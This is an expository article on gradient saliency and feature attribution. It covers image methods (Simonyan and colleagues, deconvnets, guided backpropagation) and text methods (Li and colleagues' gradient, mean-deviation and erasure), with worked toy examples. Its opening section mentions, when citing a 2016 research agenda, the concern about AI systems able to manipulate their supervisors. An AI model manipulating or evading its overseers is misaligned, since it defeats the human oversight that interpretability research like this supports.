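# Gradient saliency, highlighted inputs, and what makes causal factors a good explanation

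## What it means to explain an output by its inputs

Gradient saliency is a method for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring the parts of its input. If the model labels a photograph "cat", the method gives each pixel a number for how strongly a slight change in that pixel would change the model's score for "cat". A saliency map displays these numbers as a picture in which the high-scoring pixels stand out. The same calculation works on text, with highlighted words in place of pixels. Pixels, words and individual dimensions of word vectors are all input factors, which are parts of the input that one can score or change separately. Gradient saliency is a type of feature attribution. All feature attribution methods give each input factor a number for its part in one output, but they compute that number differently. Baehrens and colleagues reported input gradients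 for classifiers in 2010, and *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied the idea to the large image classifiers of the time.

Some of the interest came from people concerned with overseeing AI systems. A supervisor who sees only a system's outputs may miss faults, since some are easier to commit than to detect. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a program that writes novels and might plagiarise in ways that even a human reader cleverer than the program would miss. Knowing the reasons behind the program's decisions would help such a reader. The agenda therefore lists Simonyan and colleagues' work among preliminary techniques for visualising what neural networks have learned, and Baehrens and colleagues' work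 among methods that report how a classification depends on its inputs.

In 2016, they were unsure whether methods that treat a system as a black box would scale to highly capable systems. In their view, existing work had not dealt with systems able to manipulate their supervisors, and nobody yet understood what formal or statistical guarantees to ask for. They also suggested in passing that a measure of causal influence could be used to report only the most causally relevant factor in a judgement, which assumes we already know what makes one causal factor more relevant than another.

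### Scores, probabilities and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as the list of pixel values in a photograph, and returns one number for each class it can assign. These numbers are the class scores, also called logits. They can be negative and need not sum to anything in particular. The softmax formula converts them into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k)), where S(c) is the score of class c and the sum runs over all classes k.

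If the scores are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

It matters which of these numbers we explain. Suppose a change to the picture lowers the dog score from 1 to 0 and leaves the cat score at 2. The probability of "cat" rises to about 79 per cent, even though its score hasn't changed. Simonyan and colleagues used scores for this reason when they generated images typical of a class, since one can raise a class's probability merely by lowering the scores of other classes. Their saliency maps also start from the class score, as does the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). But an explanation of the cat score alone leaves out why the answer was "cat" and not "dog".

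The gradient of a class score is the list of rates at which the score changes as each input factor changes slightly:

∇S = (∂S/∂x1, ∂S/∂x2, …, ∂S/∂xn).

If the gradient's entry for x3 is 4 at the current input, raising x3 by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.04. Backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the layers. A method that changes the factors one at a time needs at least one run of the model per factor, according to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), and for an image that can mean many thousands of runs.

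With these rates one can replace the model, in the neighbourhood of one input a, by a linear stand-in. This is the first-order Taylor approximation:

S(x) ≈ S(a) + Σ (∂S/∂xi at a) · (xi − ai).

The linear approximation is exact at a, good very close to a, and may be far off elsewhere. Simonyan and colleagues base their method on it because they consider a pixel's importance easy to read in the linear case.

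### The linear case, and what nonlinearity takes away

In a linear model every factor has a fixed weight, so that S = w1x1 + … + wnxn + b, where b is a constant called the bias. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a model that predicts capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. With 100,000 dollars in x1 and 1,000 in x2, the prediction is 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 comes from x1 and 10,000 from x2. (The published text has 1,000 for this last product, but the total requires 10,000.)

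Hardly anyone disputes this way of dividing up a linear output. The products and the bias sum exactly to the output. Each product is also the amount the output would lose if its factor went to zero, whatever values the other factors have. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) observes that practitioners regularly inspect such products to debug linear models, and it treats the gradient as a deep network's natural counterpart to a linear model's weights.

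Even in a linear model, the products of weight and input leave out the bias. A model of n factors has n + 1 parameters, so a map with one entry per factor has no place for it. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) starts a longer argument from this point. How much credit each factor gets also depends on where zero lies on its scale. If a model's score rises by 1 for each degree Celsius, the product of weight and input at 20 degrees is 20. If the model is rewritten for Fahrenheit, the input becomes 68, the weight 0.556 and the product 37.8, while the bias falls by 17.8 to compensate. Every prediction stays the same, but the amount credited to temperature nearly doubles. Weight times input is really weight times the difference from a baseline, an alternative input that somebody has to choose.

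In a nonlinear model, an input may have no fixed weight of its own. For example, if S = x1·x2, the rate at which S changes with x1 is x2, and the rate at which it changes with x2 is x1. At the input (1,1), both rates are 1, so multiplying each rate by its input gives 1 for x1 and 1 for x2. These add up to 2, but the output is 1. Setting inputs to zero doesn't divide the output either, because zeroing x1, x2 or both reduces S from 1 to 0. The output comes from the two inputs in combination, and the model alone doesn't determine how to divide it between them.

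This leaves more room for disagreement when the model is more curved. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider any attribution method that meets three conditions: its attributions sum to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline, a factor that never affects the output gets zero, and the attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the attributions for each model. They prove that for a smooth model, any such method gives the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model produce only small changes in the attributions, the remainder is at most L·d·M/2, where M is the model's greatest curvature, d is the number of factors and L is a constant that depends on the method and the input. For a linear model, M is zero, so all such methods agree. For an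 image with tens of thousands of pixels, the bound is loose enough to allow methods to differ a good deal.

Ancona and colleagues similarly ask that the attributions for any group of factors add up to the change in output from setting the whole group to zero. The five methods they compare meet this requirement only when the model behaves linearly. Their explanation is that one number per factor is too little to record how factors interact.

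### Four questions behind one heat map

Someone who sees a bright patch over a cat's ears in a saliency map may draw any of four conclusions: that a slight change to the ears would change the score (local sensitivity), that the ears account for much of the score (contribution), that the ears alone would have been enough for the answer "cat" (sufficiency), or that the answer depends on the animal's having ears of that kind (dependence on facts in the world). A map that supports one of these conclusions can mislead about the others.

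In the investment model, local sensitivity and contribution rank the inputs in opposite orders, even though the model is linear and both calculations are correct. An extra dollar in x2 returns ten dollars and an extra dollar in x1 returns 1.05, so new money is better invested in x2. Yet x1 accounts for 105,000 of the 115,000 dollars returned. Ancona and colleagues call this the difference between "local" and "global" attribution, and argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want global attribution. Local sensitivity is also useful, for instance in constructing adversarial inputs, where a minimal change to an image disrupts the classification.

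Simonyan and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of the gradient and described the top-ranked ones as those that "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most", which is local sensitivity. They expected these pixels to lie on the object in the picture, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Inconsistent terms add to the confusion. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), on text models, reserves "saliency" for contribution and calls the plain gradient "sensitivity", so the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues are not saliency maps under its definition.

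The question of how much an input contributed to an output is incomplete without a baseline to compare against. Sundararajan and colleagues trace this to how people ordinarily assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture to represent that absence. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against, and to answer from knowledge of the particular problem. Sarpong and Commey show how the choice affects the result by applying the same method to the product x1·x2 at (1,1) with two baselines. The method gives each factor half the credit against (0,0), but gives x2 all the credit against (1,0), where x1 already has its final value. Both results are correct for their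 baselines. Sarpong and Commey also cite a study by Krishna and colleagues, which compared six attribution methods across four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Unstated choices such as the baseline probably account for some of that disagreement.

A set of factors is sufficient for an outcome if fixing those factors guarantees the outcome whatever values the others take, within a stated range of cases. The inputs' contributions to a score, each computed as weight times input, do not determine which sets are sufficient. Suppose three inputs can each be 0 or 1, the score is 3x1 + x2 + x3 + b, and the classifier answers "yes" when the score is above zero. At the input (1,1,1), the contributions are 3, 1 and 1 for any value of b. If b is −2, x1 alone is enough for "yes", because the score is at least 1 whatever x2 and x3 are. If b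 is −3.5, x1 alone is not enough, because the score is −0.5 when the other inputs are 0, and it takes x1 together with x2 or x3 to guarantee "yes". The sufficient sets differ because of the bias b, which the contributions omit.

All of this concerns the model. What the output depends on in the world is a separate matter, which Taylor and colleagues illustrate with a well-known parable. In the story, the US army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did suspiciously well. All the photographs of Soviet tanks had been taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one, and the network was sorting them by brightness. Taylor and colleagues add a similar story that Tom Dietterich told them about his laboratory, where a classifier learned to distinguish kinds of bugs on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles, because the staff had prepared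 the slides for different kinds on different days.

A perfect explanation of the tank network's output would highlight bright sky. It would accurately describe the network but contain no information about how Soviet tanks differ from American ones. A supervisor would find it useful because it exposes the fault, but a reader who took the same map as information about tanks would learn something false. The map also doesn't show that the brightness depended on the weather and the photographer's timetable. Finding those causes requires investigating how the pictures were taken.

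Sarpong and Commey make a related distinction between attribution and causal effect. They argue that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state. This seems too strong for the computation inside the model, because anyone can set a pixel to a new value, run the model again and observe the effect. But it is right for the world, where a change such as the sun coming out alters many pixels at once.

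### Two models with the same output

Two simple functions, each with two inputs between 0 and 1, can be checked by hand and are enough to separate several of these questions. The either-input model is f = min(1, x1 + x2), which outputs 1 if either input is 1. The both-inputs model is g = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. For example, x1 and x2 could stand for signs of a cat, such as ears and whiskers. Then f gives its full score for either sign, and g only for both together.

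| Input (x1, x2) | Either-input model f | Both-inputs model g |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Functions similar to f and g appear in the literature. Shrikumar and colleagues draw a small network that behaves like f, and they also discuss the minimum of two inputs. The minimum and the product x1·x2 both agree with g when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, but the three functions differ between those values. At (0.5, 0.5) the minimum is 0.5, the product is 0.25 and g is 0, so a result for one of them need not hold for the others.

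Both f and g output 1 at the input (1,1). In each model, x1 and x2 have the same value and interchangeable roles, so there is no reason to rank one above the other. The models differ only in their outputs at other inputs, and giving the same explanation of the 1 for both would omit that difference.

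## Gradient saliency for images

Four years before Simonyan and colleagues applied gradients to large image networks, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, used them to explain single outputs of much smaller classifiers. (The journal version of their paper dates from 2010.) They differentiate a probability. If a model with two classes gives the input x a probability p(x) of belonging to the positive class, their explanation of the output at x0 is the vector

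η(x0) = ∇p(x), taken at x = x0.

The gradient has one entry per input factor. A large absolute value marks a factor that strongly influences the probability of the positive class near x0, and the sign shows whether raising that factor makes the class more or less likely. With more than two classes, the gradient is of the probability that the assigned class is wrong, so a positive entry marks a factor whose increase makes the assigned class less likely.

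Some classifiers return only a label, which leaves no probability to differentiate. For these, Baehrens and colleagues build a stand-in that outputs probabilities. It estimates the probability of a class at a point from the labels the original classifier gave to nearby data points, giving closer points more weight. They tune the stand-in to agree with the original's labels as often as possible, then take its gradient. They acknowledge that two classifiers that agree on every label get identical explanations this way, even if they work quite differently inside.

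In one experiment, Baehrens and colleagues explained a classifier that tells handwritten 2s from 8s in 16-by-16-pixel images. For several of the 2s, the explanation vector marked the missing strokes that would have completed an 8, so some of the influential pixels were in blank parts of the image. When they changed the images step by step along the vector, some 2s turned into 8s, but others did not.

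Another experiment compared gradients with independent knowledge. The model predicted whether a chemical compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. Chemists already knew ten substructures that promote mutations and five that counteract them. Baehrens and colleagues ranked all 142 by their average gradient over 4,512 test compounds. Nine of the ten harmful substructures ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the five protective ones had a mean rank of 138. The gradients also reflected an exception known from earlier research, which had found that steroids are immune to epoxides, one of the harmful groups. Epoxides generally had positive gradients, but in steroids their gradients were just below zero. A single ranking for the whole dataset would have hidden this difference. The agreement is good evidence for the model and the gradient together, though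 a mismatch could have come from either.

Baehrens and colleagues also note that the method gives no explanation at a point where the class probability is at its maximum. The gradient there is zero, even if one factor plainly decides the class. The second derivatives can still identify that factor, but not which direction matters. Where the probability is flat, the second derivatives are zero too.

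### From class score to saliency map

The network that Simonyan and colleagues studied had a series of convolutional layers, which apply small learned filters across the image, followed by fully connected ones. They trained it on 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes from the ImageNet challenge (ILSVRC), a yearly competition in image recognition. Their procedure for an image I0 and a class c has five steps:

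1. Run the network on I0 and take the unnormalised score S_c(I0). In their examples, c is the class with the highest score.
2. Backpropagate from this score to the pixels. The result is w = ∂S_c/∂I at I0, with one entry for each colour channel of each pixel.
3. Take the absolute value of every entry.
4. Keep the largest of the three values at each pixel. The map's value at row i and column j is M_ij = max over k of |w_ijk|, where k runs over red, green and blue.
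5. Do the same for ten cropped and mirrored versions of the picture, and average the ten maps.

They offer two readings of the result. In the first, w holds the weights of the linear approximation to the network near I0, and the size of a weight measures the pixel's importance. In the second, the map ranks pixels by how little they need to change to move the score. Both follow from the same approximation, in which moving the score by a small amount δ through one channel alone takes a change of about δ/|w| in that channel. The second reading is safer because the first can lead people to treat a weight as a contribution.

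A picture with four pixels shows what the third and fourth steps throw away. Suppose each colour channel runs from 0 to 1 and backpropagation gives these entries:

| Pixel | Red | Green | Blue | Value in the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.2 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Top right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Lowering the green of the top left pixel by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.09, as would raising one channel of the top right pixel by 0.18. At the bottom right, it would take a change of 1.8 in blue, which is more than the channel's whole range. So the map correctly ranks the pixels by the smallest change in a single channel needed to raise the score by a given amount. But the top left pixel is the brightest because green there counts *against* the class, and the map doesn't show this, since the absolute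 value removes the minus sign. Baehrens and colleagues kept the signs, which in their digit pictures distinguish ink that should be added from ink that should be removed.

Taking the maximum also affects how the pixels rank. If we brighten the top right pixel by 0.1 in all three channels, the score rises by 0.15. The same change at the top left lowers the score by only 0.06, and at the bottom left it has no effect because red and green cancel. Someone interested in brightness would put the top right pixel first. Adding up the three absolute values also puts it first, with 1.5 against 1.2. Averaging over crops has a similar effect to taking the maximum, because the absolute values are taken before the average. A pixel with an entry of 0.4 in one crop and −0.4 in another gets a value of 0.4, even though changing it wouldn't change the average score over the two crops.

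The same paper also describes a separate technique, class model visualisation, which starts from a blank image and adjusts the pixels to maximise S_c(I) − λ‖I‖², where the second term penalises extreme pixel values. The resulting image shows what the network responds to for the class in general, so it doesn't explain any particular output.

### The gradients of the two example models

The either-input model f = min(1, x1 + x2) and the both-inputs model g = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) both output 1 at the input (1,1), but their gradients there differ.

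For f, the sum x1 + x2 is 2, well above the ceiling of 1. A slight change to either input leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is (0,0) and the saliency map is blank. The output does depend on the inputs, since it would be 0 if both were 0, but a reader of the map would naturally conclude that neither input mattered. This is a simple case of saturation, in which a model's output no longer responds to small changes in the factors that produced it. Second derivatives don't help either, because f is flat around (1,1).

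For g, the sum minus 1 is 1, which is above zero, so lowering either input by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.01. The gradient is (1,1), and the map shows two equally bright inputs. g outputs 0 at both (1,0) and (0,1), so neither input produces any output without the other. A reader who sees only the map is likely to think, mistakenly, that each input made a separate contribution, or that either would have produced part of the output alone. A model that doesn't need both inputs can produce the same map. f also has the gradient (1,1) at (0.2, 0.2), where its output is 0.4 and each input adds its own 0.2.

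All these gradients correctly describe local sensitivity. The two maps at (1,1) differ because g is fragile there and f is not. But a reader who wants to know what produced the output gets a wrong answer from the first map and an incomplete one from the second.

### Finding the object in the picture

Simonyan and colleagues expected the most sensitive pixels to lie on the object, and the only quantitative test in their paper measures how well the maps help to locate it. They entered the localisation task of ILSVRC-2013, in which an entry makes up to five guesses per image, each consisting of a class and a box. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the competition, an entry succeeds on an image if at least one guess has the right class and its box overlaps the box around an object of that class by more than half of the area the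 two boxes cover together.

A saliency map doesn't include a box around the object, so the researchers had to derive one. They modelled the object's colours from the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest saliency, and the background's colours from the 30 per cent with the lowest. GraphCut, a segmentation algorithm, then used these colour models to divide the whole picture into object and background, and the box went around the largest connected piece of object. They added the colour step because a saliency map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face, and a box around the face alone would fail the test.

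The method of Simonyan and colleagues had a top-5 error of 46.4 per cent. *OverFeat* (2013) won with 29.9 per cent, using a network trained on boxes that people had drawn. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists no other entries for the task. Simonyan and colleagues note that their method beat their own group's 2012 entry, which was trained with such boxes and had an error of 50.0 per cent on the same data.

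That comparison makes the maps look better than they are, because the error also counts images the entry misclassified. According to the organisers, the group's classification error was 27.0 per cent in 2012 and 15.2 per cent in 2013, while the single network alone had 17.7 per cent in 2013. If those figures apply to the localisation entries, the 2012 method misplaced the box in about 32 per cent of the images it had classified correctly, and the saliency method did so in 35 to 37 per cent. The gain over 2012 seems to have come from better classification. Still, a network trained only on labels located objects almost as well as a system trained on boxes. A year later the group did use boxes, and the network in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) won the task with an error of 25.3 per cent.

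*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) includes a baseline that uses no model, just a rectangle in the middle of the picture that covers half its area. With the correct class supplied in advance, this box had a localisation error of 46.3 per cent, against 41.7 per cent for gradient saliency on a different network. (The 2013 figure of 46.4 per cent isn't comparable, because that entry also had to find the class.) Gradient maps hold some information about where the object is. But ImageNet photographs often have one large object in the centre, so a fixed box can often locate it, and this one did better than two published saliency methods.

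The fixed box also shows why locating the object is a poor test of an explanation. It scores nearly as well as the gradient, but it can't explain any classifier's decision because it is the same for every classifier, including one with random weights. The box an annotator draws around a cat marks where the cat is in the photograph, which may have little to do with how the network arrived at "cat".

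A good explanation can also fail the test. An accurate map for the network that sorted tanks by the weather would highlight the sky, and the test would count it as a miss. Even in a sound classifier, the most sensitive pixels can lie off the object, as the blank paper in the digit experiment shows. Classifiers probably need the surroundings to recognize some classes. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* found that its maps for "ski" spread beyond the object, and suggests that the classifier needs the extra evidence.

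Researchers have nevertheless kept using boxes to judge maps. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a rival method and reports a lower localisation error than Simonyan and colleagues' procedure on the same network. *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations* (2021) finds that the gradient map of an ordinarily trained bird classifier is dispersed and misses the bird's body, and it uses box overlap as one measure of how interpretable the map is. If that classifier does rely on the background, the dispersed map is correct, and its low overlap score reflects a fault in the classifier.

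Testing whether a network uses the object or its surroundings requires changing the picture and observing the output. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* by sliding a grey square across three photographs. In one, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball", which was also in the picture. Three photographs are a small sample, but the results are evidence about what the network uses, unlike a well-placed box.

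### Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus also had their own method for tracing activity back to the pixels, the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. To find what pattern in an image had excited a given unit, they set all other units in its layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, layer by layer. Where the network kept only the largest value in a small region (max pooling), the deconvnet puts the signal back at that value's position. Where the network applied a filter, the deconvnet applies the same filter flipped. Between these steps, it sets negative values to zero, because the network's own activations are never negative and a reconstruction of them shouldn't be either.

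Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is nearly the same calculation as backpropagation. The filter and pooling steps match exactly. The difference is at the ReLU, the rectified linear unit, which outputs max(0, x) for an input x. Let R be the signal that arrives at a ReLU from the layer above during the backward pass. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out the rules side by side:

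- The gradient passes R on if x > 0, and otherwise passes on 0.
- The deconvnet passes R on if R > 0, and otherwise passes on 0. It ignores x.
- Guided backpropagation passes R on only if x > 0 and R > 0.

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation because they had built a network without max pooling. The deconvnet relies on positions recorded during max pooling, and without them it failed to produce recognisable images for the higher layers. Guided backpropagation combines the rules of the deconvnet and ordinary backpropagation to block every negative signal, which would come from units that lower the activation being visualised. They note that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient.

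The two example models show how much this one step can change. The both-inputs model g is a single ReLU with x = x1 + x2 − 1. The either-input model can be written as f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), which also has one ReLU. At the input (0.2, 0.2), the three rules give:

| Model | Output | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-input model f | 0.4 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
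| Both-inputs model g | 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

In g the ReLU is off, so small changes to the inputs don't affect the output and the gradient is zero. The deconvnet highlights both inputs anyway, because its backward pass doesn't depend on whether the ReLU is on. In f the inputs raise the output by suppressing a unit that lowers it. The signal passed back to that unit is −1, and the deconvnet and guided backpropagation both discard negative signals, so they miss the only way the inputs affect the output.

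Springenberg and colleagues compared the methods by looking at the pictures and found that guided backpropagation produced the sharpest ones. Sharpness is not evidence that a picture matches what the network does, and guided backpropagation later failed tests of whether its maps depend on the model. Its maps can also change when the function stays the same. For example, f can be rebuilt from two ReLUs, as max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), without changing any output. At (0.2, 0.2), the guided backpropagation result changes from (0,0) to (1,1), while the gradient is (1,1) for both versions.

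## Highlighting words: the methods of Li and colleagues

Pixels are already numbers, but words must be converted to numbers before we can compute gradients with respect to them. Neural networks for text represent each word as a list of numbers called a word vector, or embedding, and each number is one dimension of the vector. Training tends to give words with similar uses similar vectors, but a single dimension rarely has a meaning that a person could name. A method that scores dimensions needs a further rule to produce one score per word.

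*Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) proposed two ways of finding the important words in a sentence. One uses the gradient, and the other measures how far a word's vector lies from the average vector of the sentence. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, 2016) added a third, which removes the word and measures how the output changes. All three are heuristics, because Li and colleagues gave reasons to expect them to pick out important words but did not derive them from a definition of importance.

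### First-derivative saliency

The gradient method closely follows that of Simonyan and colleagues, but uses word vectors instead of pixels. If e stands for the vectors of all the words in a sentence, the saliency scores for class c are the absolute values |∂S_c/∂e|, one for each dimension. Li and colleagues take c to be the correct label from the dataset, so when the model makes a mistake, the map describes the score of an answer the model didn't give.

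They display one row per word and one column per dimension, so they don't have to combine the dimensions. Anyone who wants a single number per word has to choose how to combine them, and as with colour channels, the choice can change the ranking. Suppose the gradient entries are 0.3 and −0.3 for "hate", and 0.5 and 0 for "plot". Adding the absolute values ranks "hate" first, with 0.6 against 0.5. Taking the length of the vector (the square root of the sum of squares) ranks "plot" first, with 0.5 against 0.42.

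Words also differ from pixels in how they can change. A pixel can be made slightly brighter, but a small change to the vector for "hate" usually gives a vector that belongs to no word. The gradient correctly describes the function at such points, but it is a less direct guide to what would have happened if the writer had chosen another word.

Li and colleagues tried the method on three networks trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 sentences from film reviews with sentiment labels for 215,154 phrases. The simplest, a standard recurrent network, reads one word at a time and combines it with a running summary of the previous words. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates that control how much of the summary to keep and how much of the new word to add. A bidirectional LSTM (Bi-LSTM) reads the sentence in both directions. The networks classified 42.9, 46.9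 and 48.8 per cent of sentences correctly with five labels from very negative to very positive, and 85.0, 87.0 and 87.8 per cent with only positive and negative labels.

The formula uses the class score, but Li and colleagues describe their plots as showing the derivative of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. If this is the usual loss, −log P(c), its gradient is

Σ P(k)·∂S(k)/∂e − ∂S(c)/∂e, where the sum runs over all classes k.

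With the loss gradient, the scores of the other classes also affect the map. A dimension that raises every class score equally has a loss gradient of zero, although its saliency under the formula is above zero. With two classes, the size of the loss gradient is 1 − P(c) times the size of the gradient of the difference between the two scores. If that difference is equally sensitive in two networks, the one that gives the correct label 99 per cent produces values a tenth as large as the one that gives it 90 per cent. So one can compare the words within a map, but not the brightness of maps from different networks or sentences. *GrAInS* (2025) still leaves the choice open, describing the function to differentiate as the model's "output logit or loss function".

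For the sentence "I hate the movie", all three networks had high saliency on "hate". The LSTM's map was more concentrated on that word than the standard network's, and the Bi-LSTM's was almost blank for the other words. Li and colleagues suggest that the gates in the LSTM and Bi-LSTM help them filter out irrelevant words. In a longer sentence about a movie seen last night, the standard network again had high saliency on words unrelated to sentiment, although its answer was correct.

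For the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the standard network's map highlighted only the second clause, even though the network classified the sentence as very negative. When Li and colleagues gave the network "though the plot is interesting" by itself, it confidently classified the clause as positive. The negative classification must therefore have depended on "I hate the movie". This means the network had not lost the information from the first clause, although gradients in recurrent networks can shrink towards zero as backpropagation carries them back through many steps. Li and colleagues call the map's failure to highlight that clause a limitation of the method, and say that first derivatives may be too rough an approximation for highly nonlinear models.

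The map may still be right about local sensitivity. Saturation may have occurred, as in the either-input model f at (1,1): once "hate" has made the sentence very negative, slightly changing its vector makes little difference. A slight change to "interesting" could matter more, and the absolute value would hide that this word makes the sentence more positive. Li and colleagues tested neither possibility. The other two maps for this sentence look more sensible, with the LSTM's concentrated on the first clause and the Bi-LSTM's on both "hate the movie" and "plot is interesting". But the standard network's map would also have looked believable if the network had classified the sentence as positive.

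### Deviation from the mean word vector

The other method from 2015 needs no gradient. If e_ij is dimension j of word i in a sentence of N words, its score is

(e_ij − (1/N) Σ e_i′j)², where the sum runs over all words i′ in the sentence.

This is the squared distance from the sentence's average in that dimension. Li and colleagues reason that when a network learns its word vectors from scratch for a task, training should push the vectors of informative words away from the rest, so that they stand out after many layers of computation. In their pictures, the sentiment words do stand out. They note that the method works only for vectors learned this way, not for vectors taken ready-made from elsewhere.

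A more basic objection is that the calculation doesn't use the network's output. It gives the same map for "very negative" as for "very positive", so it can't explain why the network chose one over the other. It also ignores word order. "Good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same words and so have the same average vector, which means each word gets the same score in both. Even replacing every layer after the word vectors wouldn't change the map.

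We can see this in both example models if we treat x1 and x2 as one-dimensional word vectors. At (1,0), the average is 0.5 and each input scores 0.25 for both f, which outputs 1, and the both-inputs model g, which outputs 0. At (1,1), both inputs equal the average, so they score zero. The method measures how unusual a word's vector is in its sentence. This may correlate with the word's importance, but it isn't evidence of what the network did with the word.

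### Erasure

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky criticise the gradient method for relying on the "overly strong assumption" that the score is a linear combination of the input features. This is only partly fair. The gradient measures local sensitivity without that assumption, which is needed only to treat the gradient as a measure of how much a word contributed, as the 2015 paper did.

Their alternative is to erase part of the representation and run the model again. The part can be a word, a dimension of the word vectors or a unit inside the network. For a dimension d, they define importance as

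I(d) = (1/|E|) Σ [S(e,c) − S(e,c,¬d)] / S(e,c).

Here S(e,c) is −log P(c) for an example e with correct label c, S(e,c,¬d) is the same quantity after setting d to zero, and the sum runs over the set E of examples. The same formula gives a word's score, averaged over all test examples that contain the word.

The printed formula has the wrong sign. If erasing a word makes the correct label less likely, S rises and the numerator is negative, so a helpful word would get a negative score. The formula also can't give more than 1, because S is never negative. Yet the published scores go up to 104, none is below −1, and Li, Monroe and Jurafsky explain that a negative score means the model does better without the word. The scores and the explanation both fit (S′ − S)/S, where S′ is the value after erasure. Removing the minus sign from the definition of S would leave the printed formula's scores unchanged,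 because the numerator and denominator would both change sign.

Dividing by S has a large effect when the model is confident, since S is then close to zero:

| Probability before erasure | Probability after | S′ − S | (S′ − S)/S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 93 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 104 |

The probability falls by 0.6 in both of the first two rows, but the score is nine times as high in the second. The last row has the highest score, though the probability falls by only 0.1. Without the division, the order would be reversed.

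This affects the comparison of networks. The Bi-LSTM's top-ranked word is "masterpiece", which scores 104. It scores 32 in the ordinary LSTM and 3.3 in the standard recurrent network, whose top word, "pathetic", scores 8.3. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky conclude that the Bi-LSTM is the most sensitive to the removal of sentiment words and the standard network the least, and they again credit the gates. But the Bi-LSTM was also the most accurate of the three, with 52.6 per cent against 50.1 and 45.3, and if it was more confident too, the division alone would raise its scores. The order also varies from word to word, as "hated" scores 4.3 in the standard network and 3.5 in the ordinary LSTM.

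Negative scores help find errors because they mark words that lowered the probability of the correct label. The word "revelatory" scores −0.90 in the Bi-LSTM for the negatively labelled sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". A score of −0.90 could mean, for example, that removing the word raised the probability of the correct label from 0.10 to 0.79. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky found several recurring patterns among such words. Some describe the film's content without judging it, such as "shame" in a review of a film that evokes shame. Others change their meaning in context, as in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". Others appear in unreal or ironic statements ("i should be enjoying this") or in a clause that the rest of the sentence outweighs, as with "revelatory". Gradient saliency couldn't have separated these words from helpful ones, because it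 discards the sign.

The researchers also applied the method to single dimensions of GloVe, a ready-made set of 50-dimensional word vectors. Dimension 31 dominated the importance scores in almost all of eight language tasks. When they removed it and retrained the networks, dimension 26 became dominant. After they removed both, importance spread over many dimensions, and accuracy barely changed. For tagging parts of speech, it was 91.2 per cent with all dimensions and 91.4 per cent without these two. Both dimensions correlate with how frequent a word is. So a high importance score shows that a particular trained network relies on a dimension, but a retrained network may do the task just as well without it.

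### The fewest words that change the answer

Scoring words one at a time can miss phrases that work together. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky therefore also look for the smallest set of words D whose removal changes the label that the model gives to a text e:

minimise |D| subject to L(e − D) ≠ L(e),

where L is the model's label and |D| is the number of words in D. Trying every set is feasible only for very short texts. A text of 120 words, the average length of the hotel reviews they used, has 7,140 pairs of words, 280,840 triples and about 10³⁶ subsets in all.

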